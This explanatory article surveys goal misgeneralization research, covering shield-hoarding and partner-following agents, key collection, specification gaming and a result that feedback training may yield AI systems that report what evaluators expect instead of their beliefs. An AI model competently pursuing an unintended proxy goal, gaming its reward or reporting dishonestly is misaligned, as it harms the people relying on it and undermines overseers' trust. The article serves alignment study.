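# Protective and cooperative behaviours that persist after their purpose disappears in gridworld agents

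## How gridworld agents learn, and how a behaviour can lose its purpose

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm gradually changes the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Designers choose the reward in the hope that an agent that collects a lot of it will do what they want.

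An agent can learn to protect itself or follow a partner because doing so brings reward during training, and it may continue after the reward stops. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes three agents whose behaviour outlasts its usefulness: one collects shields, one follows a partner and one fells trees.

### A mouse, a grid and some cheese

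In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe a gridworld as a two-dimensional grid of cells, like a chessboard, in which the agent occupies one cell and can move up, down, left or right into an adjacent one. Their grids measure at most ten cells by ten. They chose such minimal environments because the learning problem is then very simple and few other factors can confuse the results.

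*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, uses the example of an agent in such a grid, a mouse looking for cheese. At each step the mouse receives an observation (here, a view of the whole grid) and takes one of the four moves as its action. Under the rewards used by Leike and colleagues, each step would lose the mouse 1 point and reaching the cheese would earn it 50. An episode runs from the mouse's starting position until it reaches the cheese or 100 steps have passed, and then the environment resets. A mouse that reaches the cheese in eight moves would finish with 42 points, and one that wanders until time runs out would finish with minus 100.

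The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. The training algorithm runs the policy for many episodes and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time, so a move that loses a point now can still be right if it leads to the cheese. Algorithms usually discount later rewards somewhat and maximize $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where $R_1$ is the next reward and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1.

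After training ends, the agent's weights normally stay fixed. The agent still reacts to what it observes, but a bad reward no longer changes the rule it follows.

### What the reward leaves open

Training rewards an agent only for what it does in the situations it meets, so the reward does not determine what the agent will do in others. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the top-left corner during training. The rules "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-left corner" then produce the same moves and the same points in every episode, so more training on the same grids does not reward one rule over the other. The two rules lead to different moves only when the cheese is somewhere else.

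The corner in this example is a proxy, meaning something the agent pursues that went along with the intended goal in training but is not that goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the idea exact. They write $R$ for the true goal and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect under $R$ in a layout $\theta$. A layout fails to distinguish the two goals if

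$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In such a layout an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and lose nothing. Layouts that do tell the goals apart need not be wholly absent from training for trouble to arise. If they are rare enough, a mouse that ignores the cheese gives up so little reward on average that training may leave it alone.

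A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. It causes problems here when following the proxy does no harm in the training layouts but a lot of harm in the later ones.

Some agents behave erratically in unfamiliar situations, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their agents' choices were largely predictable. They trained 108 agents in 8-by-8 mazes, each with a single object to reach, and gave some of the agents a second round of training with a different object. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training had never rewarded a choice between objects. The researchers gave each object one score per agent, and for about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object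 the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first round of training also survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked.

More accurate feedback does not remove the ambiguity by itself either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that an AI system reports its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct. Training may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true, and this agent can be indistinguishable from an honest one until the evaluators are wrong about something.

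### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization. The agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this in deep reinforcement learning, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the coin stood at the far right of every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, often straight past the coin.

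Another of their experiments is closer to the shield case. An agent in a maze earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys could not increase its reward.

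An early version of that paper used the term "objective robustness failure", and the team then adopted the current name, which Shah had proposed. As has become usual, *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) credits Langosco's team with introducing the concept in deep reinforcement learning and Shah's team with generalizing it.

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* has three conditions, all of which concern the new setting:

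- The agent could achieve the intended goal there.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The mouse meets all three conditions if it can find its way through any grid, passes the cheese by and reliably ends up in the corner. The conditions concern ability and behaviour, so there is no need to show that the network contains anything like a wish to be in the corner. It is debatable how much ability the word "could" requires, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that neither the Langosco nor the Shah paper formally defines how low the reward must fall.

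A faulty reward is a different problem. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for standing in the corner, its walk there would be specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Langosco and colleagues tell the two apart by the agent's score on the reward it trained on, which is high when the reward is faulty and low when the agent misgeneralizes. Leike and colleagues had made a similar distinction five years earlier by giving each environment a second, hidden score for what the designers really want. They call it a specification problem when the hidden score and the reward differ, and a robustness problem when the two agree and the agent still does badly.

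In large systems, it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, an Alignment Forum post by the DeepMind researchers, discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that would give advice on robbing a grocery store. Its training was meant to make it harmless, but the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first. It is unclear whether they would have preferred a refusal, and therefore whether the model misgeneralized or did what they rewarded. Small simulated worlds avoid this problem because the reward rule is short and everyone can read it.

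An agent may also break down and act in a way that fits no goal, for example if its observations are suddenly flipped. Langosco and colleagues tested whether a calculation could distinguish such a breakdown from misgeneralization. They took a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal and constructed two policies that failed when the maze changed. One walked to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The other had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started from a different cell. For each path, they computed the probability that the policy was heading for some cell rather than following a rule with no aim. This probability was 0.9999 for the policy that went to the old position and about 0.07 for the one that got stuck. They regard misgeneralization as potentially the more dangerous failure, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to bring about very bad outcomes,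 while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

### Three ways for a purpose to vanish

A behaviour has a purpose here as long as some condition makes it raise reward. For collecting shields, that condition is the presence of monsters. The three DeepMind cases differ in how the condition disappears, and so in whether the agent can learn from the change.

A behaviour's purpose can disappear partway through an episode, after training has ended. In Monster Gridworld, the agent gains 1 point per apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If it is holding a shield when caught, it loses nothing, and the monster and the shield both disappear. According to the video page for *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting many extra shields in a 200-step test after all the monsters were gone. The agent could see that no monsters were left, but its policy was fixed,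 so it could adapt only if it had already learned to act differently when there were none.

A change of partner can have the same effect, even when the task and the reward stay the same. In the partner case, an agent has to discover a rewarded order for visiting coloured spheres, and during training a scripted expert demonstrates one. The researchers then replaced the expert with an anti-expert, which always goes to a wrong next sphere, and the agent followed that too. The change shows in the partner's route and in the penalties that follow. The agent observes its rewards, but again its weights no longer change in response to them.

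In the third way, the agent itself removes the condition while it is still learning. The agent in Tree Gridworld earns reward by felling trees, which grow back, and it trains continuously in a world that never resets. It learns to fell trees as fast as it can, which earns reward only until they run out. There is no separate test, but *more examples of goal misgeneralization* argues that none is needed, because whenever an agent acts, its past experience serves as the training and the present moment as the test. Because learning continues, the reward can eventually correct the policy, but only after the damage is done. The agent learns restraint only after overharvesting, so it had none to lose before the first collapse.

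A safety proxy is a proxy that looks like a property a designer might want in a safe system, such as self-protection, deference to a partner or restraint. The shield and partner agents each acquired one. The tree agent developed restraint, but only late.

### Two designed cases and one found by chance

The partner case came out of research with another aim. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the Cultural General Intelligence Team wanted agents that could learn a skill by watching an expert and still use it after the expert had left. The agents also developed a habit of following the expert. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, call the result an example "that we didn't design", although replacing the expert with an anti-expert was a deliberate test.

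It is also the only one of the three not set in a gridworld. Its environment, GoalCycle3D, is a 3D physical simulation with bumpy ground and obstacles, in square worlds 16 to 37 metres across. The agent senses its surroundings with simulated laser beams and can walk, turn, jump and crouch. Its task, however, comes from a gridworld called Goal Cycle, which Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) built in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agents in Goal Cycle travel between identical-looking tiles and receive a penalty for visiting them in the wrong order.

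The researchers designed the other two cases to show the effect. One of them recalled the process in the discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, warning that some details were probably wrong. Tree Gridworld was originally meant to be the shield case without episodes, but the team could not find an algorithm that worked for it, and the agent typically did not learn to collect shields. The agent began to learn once they removed the shields. The team also tried many other ideas that never gave results clean enough to publish. The two gridworlds are therefore good evidence that the effect can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does. The partner case is slightly better evidence of frequency because nobody had arranged the training to produce the effect, but it is a single case.

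From the start, the team intended shields in Monster Gridworld to matter a great deal in short training episodes and much less in long ones. In one early version, the agent ignored the shields and ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent.

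## Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

Monster Gridworld has a grid of 14 by 14 cells. An episode starts with the agent, five monsters, five shields and five apples on the grid. The monsters chase the agent while it tries to collect apples. As noted earlier, an apple earns 1 point, a collision without a shield costs 1, and a collision with a shield costs only the shield and destroys the monster. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the remaining rules:

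- After a collision without a shield, the monster stays on the grid and can strike again.
- The agent can hold at most ten shields. Picking one up earns no points.
- On each turn, the remaining monsters have a 20% chance of moving twice.

According to the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, apples and shields appear and disappear during an episode, while the number of monsters can only fall. An agent attacked without a shield loses a point and keeps playing, although the post incorrectly states that monsters destroy it.

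The agent sees the whole grid as four layers, one each for the agent itself, monsters, shields and apples. Each layer has a 1 in every cell that holds that kind of object and a 0 everywhere else. The agent also receives the number of shields it is holding. When no monsters remain, the monster layer contains only zeros.

The researchers published a short stretch of play, steps 10 to 14 of one episode:

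| Step | Reward | Shields held | Monsters left | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 0 | 5 | Monsters attack the agent, which has no shield |
| 11 | −1 | 0 | 5 | They attack again |
| 12 | −2 | 1 | 5 | The monsters happen to move twice, and then the agent reaches a shield |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 4 | The agent uses the shield and destroys a monster |
| 14 | 0 | 1 | 4 | The agent picks up another shield |

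The agent lost 4 points in three steps, the value of four apples. The shield it reached at step 12 prevented the loss of a point at step 13 and permanently removed one monster. Four monsters remained at step 14, when a 25-step episode would have had 11 steps left.

### What a shield is worth

An apple is always worth 1 point, but a shield's value depends on how many monsters remain and how many shields the agent already holds.

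Suppose that $m$ monsters remain and the agent holds $s$ shields. Suppose also that a monster would hit an unshielded agent $c$ times per step on average, and that $T$ steps remain after the collision in which the agent uses the shield. If every monster reaches the agent before the episode ends, and later points count as much as earlier ones, the next shield is worth roughly

$$v \approx \begin{cases} 1 + cT & \text{if } s < m, \\ 0 & \text{if } s \geq m. \end{cases}$$

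The 1 is the point the agent would have lost in the collision itself. The term $cT$ covers the later hits that the destroyed monster can no longer make. If a monster would otherwise hit the agent once every ten steps, and 50 steps remain, the shield is worth about 6 points.

When five monsters are on the grid and the agent has no shields, each of the next five shields is worth more than an apple. A sixth is worth nothing because there are only five monsters to use shields on. With one monster left, only one shield is valuable. With no monsters left, every shield is useless, and fetching one takes steps the agent could have spent walking to an apple. The agent can carry up to ten shields, twice as many as it could ever need.

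*Goal Misgeneralization* describes the best policy as focusing on shields while monsters are present and on apples when there are none. By the calculation above, the agent can switch to apples earlier, as soon as it holds one shield for each remaining monster. The forum post lists "collect exactly 5 shields, and then collect apples" among the goals that might work about equally well in training. An agent that followed this rule would also do well in a long episode, even though the rule does not mention monsters, so not every unintended rule an agent might learn would show up as a fault.

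Shields never earned the agent points directly, so it had to learn their value from the losses they prevented. Over millions of episodes, the agent tended to lose fewer points after walking to a shield. As with the cheese and the corner, "go to shields" and "go to shields while there are monsters" receive the same credit whenever a monster is on the grid.

### Three lengths of training and one test

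The researchers trained ten agents on each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps) and tested them all on 200-step episodes. The ten agents for each length had different random seeds, which determine chance events such as the network's starting weights. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off. That is about 120 million episodes of 25 steps, or 15 million episodes of 200.

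At each length, the researchers discarded the best and the worst agent and ran the other eight for 100 test episodes each, so every average covers 800 episodes. An agent that moved at random served as a baseline.

The 25-step agents trained extensively, but almost never on a grid without monsters. To clear the grid, an agent has to find five shields and collide with five monsters, which usually takes more than 25 steps. After 25 steps, the grid resets with five new monsters. In longer episodes, trained agents often destroy all the monsters with many steps left.

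This also explains why the 100-step and 200-step agents behave almost alike, with curves that mostly overlap in the published chart. If an agent cleared the grid at step 30, for example, it would spend 70% of a 100-step episode without monsters and 85% of a 200-step episode. Both agents would get plenty of practice at collecting apples safely, and the extra practice in the longer episodes would make little difference.

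In the test, the 25-step agents' shield-collecting persisted only in part once the monsters were gone. They shifted towards apples, but less than the 200-step agents did, and they collected more shields and fewer apples than those agents. The video page for *Goal Misgeneralization* similarly reports that the 25-step agent "doesn't switch completely", while the 100-step agent switches almost exclusively to apples.

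After the monsters were gone, the 100-step and 200-step agents collected shields at roughly the same rate as an agent that moves at random. They seem to have stopped seeking shields and merely walked over some on the way to apples. The 25-step agents collected more shields than the random agent, and this excess is the behaviour that persisted after its purpose disappeared.

### How far the result can be trusted

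The chart shows averages for each step of the episode, which combine episodes where the last monster has gone with episodes where one survives and the agent still has a good reason to pick up a shield. The videos, however, show a 25-step agent collecting many extra shields on a grid with no monsters. The researchers label these videos as cherry-picked and provide randomly selected ones beside them. The videos are better evidence of what the agent is doing, but the averages are better for estimating the size of the effect.

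Besides changing the number of monsters, a longer episode can leave an agent that keeps collecting with more shields than it usually held in training, and the agent observes that number. If the network kept the memory unit that the team used for the video game CoinRun, that memory had also never run for more than 25 steps in training. A cleaner test would start the 25-step agent on a fresh grid with no monsters and no shields in hand, but *Goal Misgeneralization* does not report one. It also does not report agents trained on episodes between 25 and 100 steps long, so it is unclear how much monster-free practice is enough.

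Leaving out the best and worst agents makes the averages steadier but hides some of the differences between agents, which can be large in experiments of this kind. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examined an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The researchers trained more than 1,000 agents and found that changing only the random seed could change the preference. They also found that shrinking the images had made the lines invisible about 50% of the time and the gems only about 20% of the time, so they redesigned the objects. Monster Gridworld avoids this visibility problem because every object appears clearly in its own layer. Its agents can still differ by random seed, however, so an average over eight agents could come from eight moderate hoarders or from a few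 extreme ones.

A commenter in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that the case shows a lack of capability, because the environment suddenly changes and the agent, with no way to learn from the change, naturally fails. But the 100-step and 200-step agents could not learn during the test either, and they switched to apples. They differed from the 25-step agent in their earlier practice on grids without monsters. It remains debatable whether the 25-step agent pursues a different goal or lacks a skill, but its fixed weights alone cannot explain its behaviour.

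### What the tuning reveals

Monster Gridworld needed a lot of adjustment before it gave clean results. For example, early agents fled instead of collecting shields, so the monsters were made to move twice on some turns. These double moves give a monster an average speed of 1.2 cells per turn, against 1 for the agent. On open ground, a monster that starts five cells behind a fleeing agent would need about 25 turns to catch it, and without double moves it would never catch up. The edges of the grid and the other four monsters make a long escape much harder, so an agent does better to collect a shield.

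In another early version, the agent never learned to plan its route and seemed to wander almost at random. The researcher who recalled this wasn't sure why, but suspected that the apples and shields were too densely packed. An agent that finds something useful wherever it goes gains little from planning. The team probably fixed this by using fewer objects or a larger grid. In the final version, the ten apples and shields at the start take up about one cell in twenty.

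These adjustments show that the effect depends on three features of the environment, which the team chose with the effect in mind. Shields had to be the best defence against the monsters, or the agent would not have learned to seek them. Seeking them also had to take some skill, or the agent's behaviour in the test would have looked like aimless wandering. Finally, the training episodes had to end before the agent could get much practice without monsters around. An environment that lacks even one of these features might never produce an agent that hoards shields.

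The result therefore doesn't show how common the effect is. *Goal Misgeneralization* proposes a more systematic study to estimate this, which would vary features in testing that were fixed during training and count how often the agent pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues also invited follow-up work on how likely the problem is in practice.

In the LessWrong thread, one of the researchers agreed that systems of the time did not, by default, misgeneralize while staying so competent, but did not expect this to hold for more general and more capable systems. A 14-by-14 grid offers little evidence for or against this forecast.

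### Replications and related experiments

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Monster Gridworld result. The closest thing is *jaxgmg*, an open-source library for studying goal misgeneralization, which includes an environment called Monster World where the experiment could be repeated. This environment can place the agent and the monsters in mazes, and it calculates shortest paths so the monsters can find their way. However, the library's documentation describes it as unfinished, its training program runs only in a different environment, Cheese in the Corner, and it includes no agents trained to collect shields.

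Computing time should not be much of an obstacle. On a laptop, the library simulates about 597,000 steps of Monster World per second on a 13-by-13 grid with an agent that moves at random. At that rate, 3 billion steps would take less than an hour and a half. Training the network would add time, and a full repetition would need 30 agents, but a small research group could manage it.

Experiments in which an agent collects keys it cannot use provide better support. Like shields, keys are a means to something else and lose their value once the agent has enough. In the original Keys and Chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent sometimes tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. It could spend the rest of the episode doing this while chests remained unopened. The team suggested that the agent learned to value keys partly because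 it picked them up more often than it earned a reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt this experiment as a gridworld. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of training mazes that resembled the test mazes, from none to all. Under ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, the agent kept putting too much effort into keys until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests.

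This result helps explain the partial shift in Monster Gridworld. The 25-step agents probably saw an empty grid occasionally, since monsters were present almost all the time but not always. In Keys and Chests, occasional exceptions were not enough to correct the agent. However, the 10% figure is a share of mazes rather than steps, and it may not apply to monsters and shields.

An important difference between the two cases is that the researchers changed the ratio of keys to chests themselves, whereas in Monster Gridworld they only let the episode run longer and the agent removed the monsters.

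A language model behaved similarly in a recent experiment, but the cause was different. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text version of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest path, 75% went towards the key.

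In another test, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs without it. That difference could easily be chance, because there were only about 100 pairs of runs.

Arghal and colleagues had not trained the model in grids where keys were useful. It may have learned to associate keys with goals from its training text, or it may have treated the mention of keys in its instructions as a hint. The experiment shows that useless objects can attract a very different kind of agent, but not that a behaviour outlasted the reward that produced it.

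### Self-protection as a safety proxy

A designer might well want an agent to protect itself, for instance because a damaged robot is expensive. In Monster Gridworld, the 25-step agent does this properly while there are monsters. It goes wrong only after the monsters are gone, when it keeps collecting shields and so becomes less useful.

Suppose two agents have destroyed their last monsters by step 30 and can each pick up an apple every five steps. An agent that goes only for apples will collect 34 more by step 200, while one that spends half its time on shields will collect 17. Neither can lose any more points, because nothing is left to attack it. An agent that collected only shields from then on would keep its points but gain no more.

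The usual safety measures would therefore miss the problem. Surplus shields cause no collisions, so counting collisions would not reveal it. A tester who watched only the first 25 steps would see the agent collecting shields, which is mostly what it should do at that stage. The fault appears in the number of apples collected, and only if the test continues after the last monster is gone. The tester also needs to know how many apples a good agent would collect, which is why the comparison with the 200-step agents matters.

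To show this problem, an agent must also defend itself well enough to destroy all five monsters. An agent that can't would always have a reason to collect another shield. A more capable agent destroys the monsters sooner, so it can waste more of the episode collecting shields it no longer needs.

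## Following a partner that leads the wrong way

Following a partner stops being useful when the partner leads the wrong way, just as collecting shields does when the monsters are gone. The partner example is set in a 3D world, but Goal Cycle, the earlier gridworld by Ndousse and colleagues, shows why following is worth learning.

### A gridworld where mistakes are expensive

Goal Cycle has a 13 by 13 grid with three goal tiles and some obstacles, which move to new places at the start of each episode. The tiles look identical, and the agent has to visit them repeatedly in a certain order that it cannot see. It always earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches. After that, it earns 1 point for reaching the correct next tile and loses 1.5 points for reaching a wrong one. The agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of the grid, and obstacles block its view.

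Other agents on the grid collect their own rewards and gain nothing by teaching. Each agent's colour shows its recent success, shifting from red towards blue as the agent collects rewards and returning to red after a penalty. Ndousse and colleagues call this a prestige cue, because people and animals prefer to learn from individuals who seem successful.

For an agent on its own, the puzzle is easy in principle. There are only two ways to cycle through three tiles, so a single mistake gives the order away, and an agent that used this clue could score on every later tile. A beginner doesn't yet know how to use the clue. If it picks one of the other two tiles at random after the first, it can expect

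$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1.5) = -0.25$$

points, and each further random guess costs it the same on average. Stopping after the first tile guarantees 1 point. Every agent that trained alone settled on stopping. To obtain competent experts, the researchers had to start their training with a small penalty and raise it gradually.

When the penalty was removed altogether, agents learned to find the order by themselves and had no incentive to learn from the experts around them. Following therefore had a purpose in the same sense as collecting shields, because it was useful when there was something harmful to avoid.

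### Making an expert worth watching

Putting two experts in the grid was not enough. Agents that trained beside them with a standard algorithm also stopped after one tile, in every run. The reason lies in the learning rule, which in its basic form adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $R_t$ is the total discounted reward that follows. The rule makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it. An agent that has taken its first tile and then stands still earns nothing more, so every later $R_t$ is zero, and watching an expert complete a perfect circuit does not change the agent's weights.

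Ndousse and colleagues solved this by giving the network a second job. From its current view and its chosen action, it also had to predict its next view, and training reduced the average error

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \right|,$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $T$ is the number of steps. Experts move around in that view, so the network can't predict it well without anticipating where they will go. The error provides something to learn from at every step, with or without reward. It doesn't reward copying, however. It leads the network to represent what the expert is doing, and the ordinary reward then determines whether the agent makes use of this.

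With the prediction loss, most runs outperformed the experts, although some failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed once the expert had found the order. These experts had no secret knowledge and could make mistakes at the start of every episode. Their colour showed when they had stopped making mistakes, so the agents had a reason to be selective about when to follow.

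Agents learn to follow a partner only when following increases their reward, which doesn't happen in every environment. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes agents that trained alongside experts in a much more open-ended game. They accomplished almost the same number of things per episode whether or not they could see an expert, and adding a loss modelled on the one in Goal Cycle made no clear difference.

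### Forgetting how to work alone

Relying on experts also hurt the agents in Goal Cycle. In one run that Ndousse and colleagues tracked closely, the agent at first explored for itself and did well when tested alone. After about 500,000 episodes it had become reliant on the experts, and its score with them kept rising while its score alone fell. Without an expert to follow, it no longer tried the tiles at all, which the researchers describe as a safe but conservative strategy.

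They then took the agent from around that point in training and changed the mix of episodes to 75% alone and 25% with experts. This agent could still solve the three-tile task alone, and it followed experts about as well as the agent that never trained alone. It also did better alone than agents that had never trained with anyone else, but this is a weak comparison because those agents never got past the first tile. The result also comes from a single run. Still, it fits the pattern in Monster Gridworld, where agents handled an empty grid well if they had spent enough of their training on one.

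How a learner uses what it sees may also matter. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) compares two kinds of simulated learners. Some let an expert's choices influence their decisions directly, while others use those choices to adjust the value they assign to each option. Both kinds beat the best solo learner while the expert was present. After the expert left, the learners that had adjusted their values maintained stable performance.

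Training without a partner prepares an agent for a partner's absence, but not for a bad partner. Ndousse and colleagues ran two experiments with less reliable partners. When the experts were imperfect, the agents still beat those that trained alone, but they surpassed their experts in only one run in five. In the other experiment, two agents that moved at random accompanied the experts in a maze, and the trained agents coped well. Neither experiment is a strong test of trust, because an agent that moves at random doesn't lead anywhere in particular, and there were still experts to follow. The researchers left partners with different goals to future work.

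### The same game in three dimensions

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, published the journal version of the DeepMind work on GoalCycle3D. Coloured spheres replace the tiles, and the rewards change slightly:

- The first sphere the agent enters earns 1 point, as does each correct next one.
- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the agent then continues as if that sphere had been its first.
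- Going back into the sphere it has just left earns nothing.

The order counts in either direction. With $n$ spheres, an agent that picks an order at random therefore has a chance of

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

of getting it right. This is one in three with four spheres, one in twelve with five and one in sixty with six. The researchers always used at least four, so a guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

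According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the partner is a scripted bot that receives the correct order at the start, so it never has to search for it. The agent's sensors report colour only for spheres, so a partner's colour can't show how well it is doing. The 3D version therefore lacks both things that gave gridworld agents a reason to hold back, which were experts that began by making mistakes and a visible record of their success.

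Two additions to the training made the agent a good follower. The first was expert dropout, in which the bot has a small chance at each step of disappearing from the agent's view or, if already hidden, reappearing. An agent that only follows the bot gets little reward while the bot is hidden, so an agent that memorizes the route gets more. The agent's network has a memory for this purpose.

The other addition was an attention loss, which penalised the network during training for errors in predicting the partner's position relative to the agent. The loss applied only while the partner was visible, and the trained agent doesn't need it. Like the prediction loss in Goal Cycle, it draws the network's attention to the partner without rewarding the agent for following.

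The researchers removed one component at a time to see which mattered. Agents trained without an expert, without a memory or without the attention loss learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored zero. An agent whose expert never dropped out during training could follow but not remember, and its score collapsed once the expert left.

### Measuring how much an agent gets from its partner

To track all this, Bhoopchand and colleagues defined a score called cultural transmission:

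$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

$E$ is the number of points the expert earns in an episode. The other terms are the agent's points when the expert stays for the full episode ($A_{\text{full}}$), leaves halfway through ($A_{\text{half}}$) or never appears ($A_{\text{solo}}$).

Suppose the expert earns 20 points. A pure follower also earns 20 if the expert stays, 10 if it leaves halfway and none if it never appears. Its score is

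$$\frac{20 + 10 - 2 \times 0}{2 \times 20} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75.$$

An agent that remembers the route keeps earning points after the expert leaves. If an agent can find the order by itself, the expert's presence doesn't help it, so its score is 0 however many points it earns.

| Agent | Expert stays | Expert leaves halfway | No expert | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows but forgets | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
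| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In a simple world with four spheres and no obstacles, the agent's training passed through all three of these conditions after a slow start:

1. The agent learned to move around and explore, but its points hardly increased.
2. It learned to follow the bot, and its CT score rose to 0.75.
3. It learned to remember the route while the bot was hidden, and its score approached 1.
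4. It learned to find the order by experimenting, and its score fell back towards 0 while its points continued to rise.

In the final phase the agent beat the bot, partly because the bot always walks to the centre of a sphere, whereas touching the edge is enough to score. An agent that trained without an expert never discovered how to experiment, so following helped the agent become independent.

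The agent that later met the anti-expert was trained differently. To prepare it for harder worlds, the researchers used automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of tasks when the agent does well and narrows it when the agent struggles. They judged how well the agent was doing by its CT score, which the method kept between about 0.75 and 0.85. An agent that no longer needed its partner would have scored close to 0, so the method kept the agent at a stage where it still got much of its reward by using what the partner knew.

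### The anti-expert

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind researchers tested this agent with three kinds of partner: the usual expert, one that moved at random, and the always-wrong anti-expert. They ran 100 random seeds for each kind, in worlds 32 metres across with obstacles and five spheres. The partner stayed for the whole episode instead of dropping in and out.

The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far below a policy that acts at random. Its observations include its past rewards, so it kept following even though each wrong sphere gave it direct evidence of a problem.

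The losses add up quickly. The first sphere earns 1 point whatever it is, and every wrong one after it costs 1, so an agent that has followed the anti-expert to $k$ spheres has

$$1 - (k-1) = 2 - k$$

points. After ten spheres it has −8. An agent that followed an expert would have 10, and one that stopped after its first sphere would have 1.

Breaking away from the anti-expert would not have required much. If the five spheres are numbered 1 to 5 in the correct order, the correct moves from sphere 1 are to 2 and 5, because either direction counts, and the wrong moves are to 3 and 4. An anti-expert can make a wrong move every time by going from 1 to 3, 5, 2, 4 and back to 1.

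Suppose the agent has followed the anti-expert to sphere 3 and lost a point. It has now learned that 1 and 3 are not neighbours. Two of the three remaining spheres are correct, so if the agent left its partner and picked one of the three at random, it would earn a third of a point on average. If it follows the anti-expert to sphere 5, it will certainly lose another point.

For comparison, the researchers flipped the same agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually finishes with 0 or 1 point, so after ten spheres the capable follower, with −8, would be 8 or 9 points behind the agent with the flipped view. The follower loses more because it still navigates well enough to get around every obstacle to the next penalty.

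In the test, the partner was also present more constantly than in training. That can't explain the gap between the expert and the anti-expert, because both stayed throughout, but it might have made the agent less inclined to set off by itself. The other DeepMind team's experiment with a misleading partner that left provides evidence on this point.

### Repeating the wrong route alone

Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted the agent's movements in three episodes. In the first, the agent had no partner bot and could not solve the task, so it is debatable whether the agent has the wrong goal or only lacks a skill. In the second, a bot demonstrated a correct route for the first half of the episode and then disappeared. The agent visited the spheres in the correct order throughout. In the third, the bot demonstrated a wrong route for the first half, and the agent followed it and kept repeating it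 after the bot disappeared.

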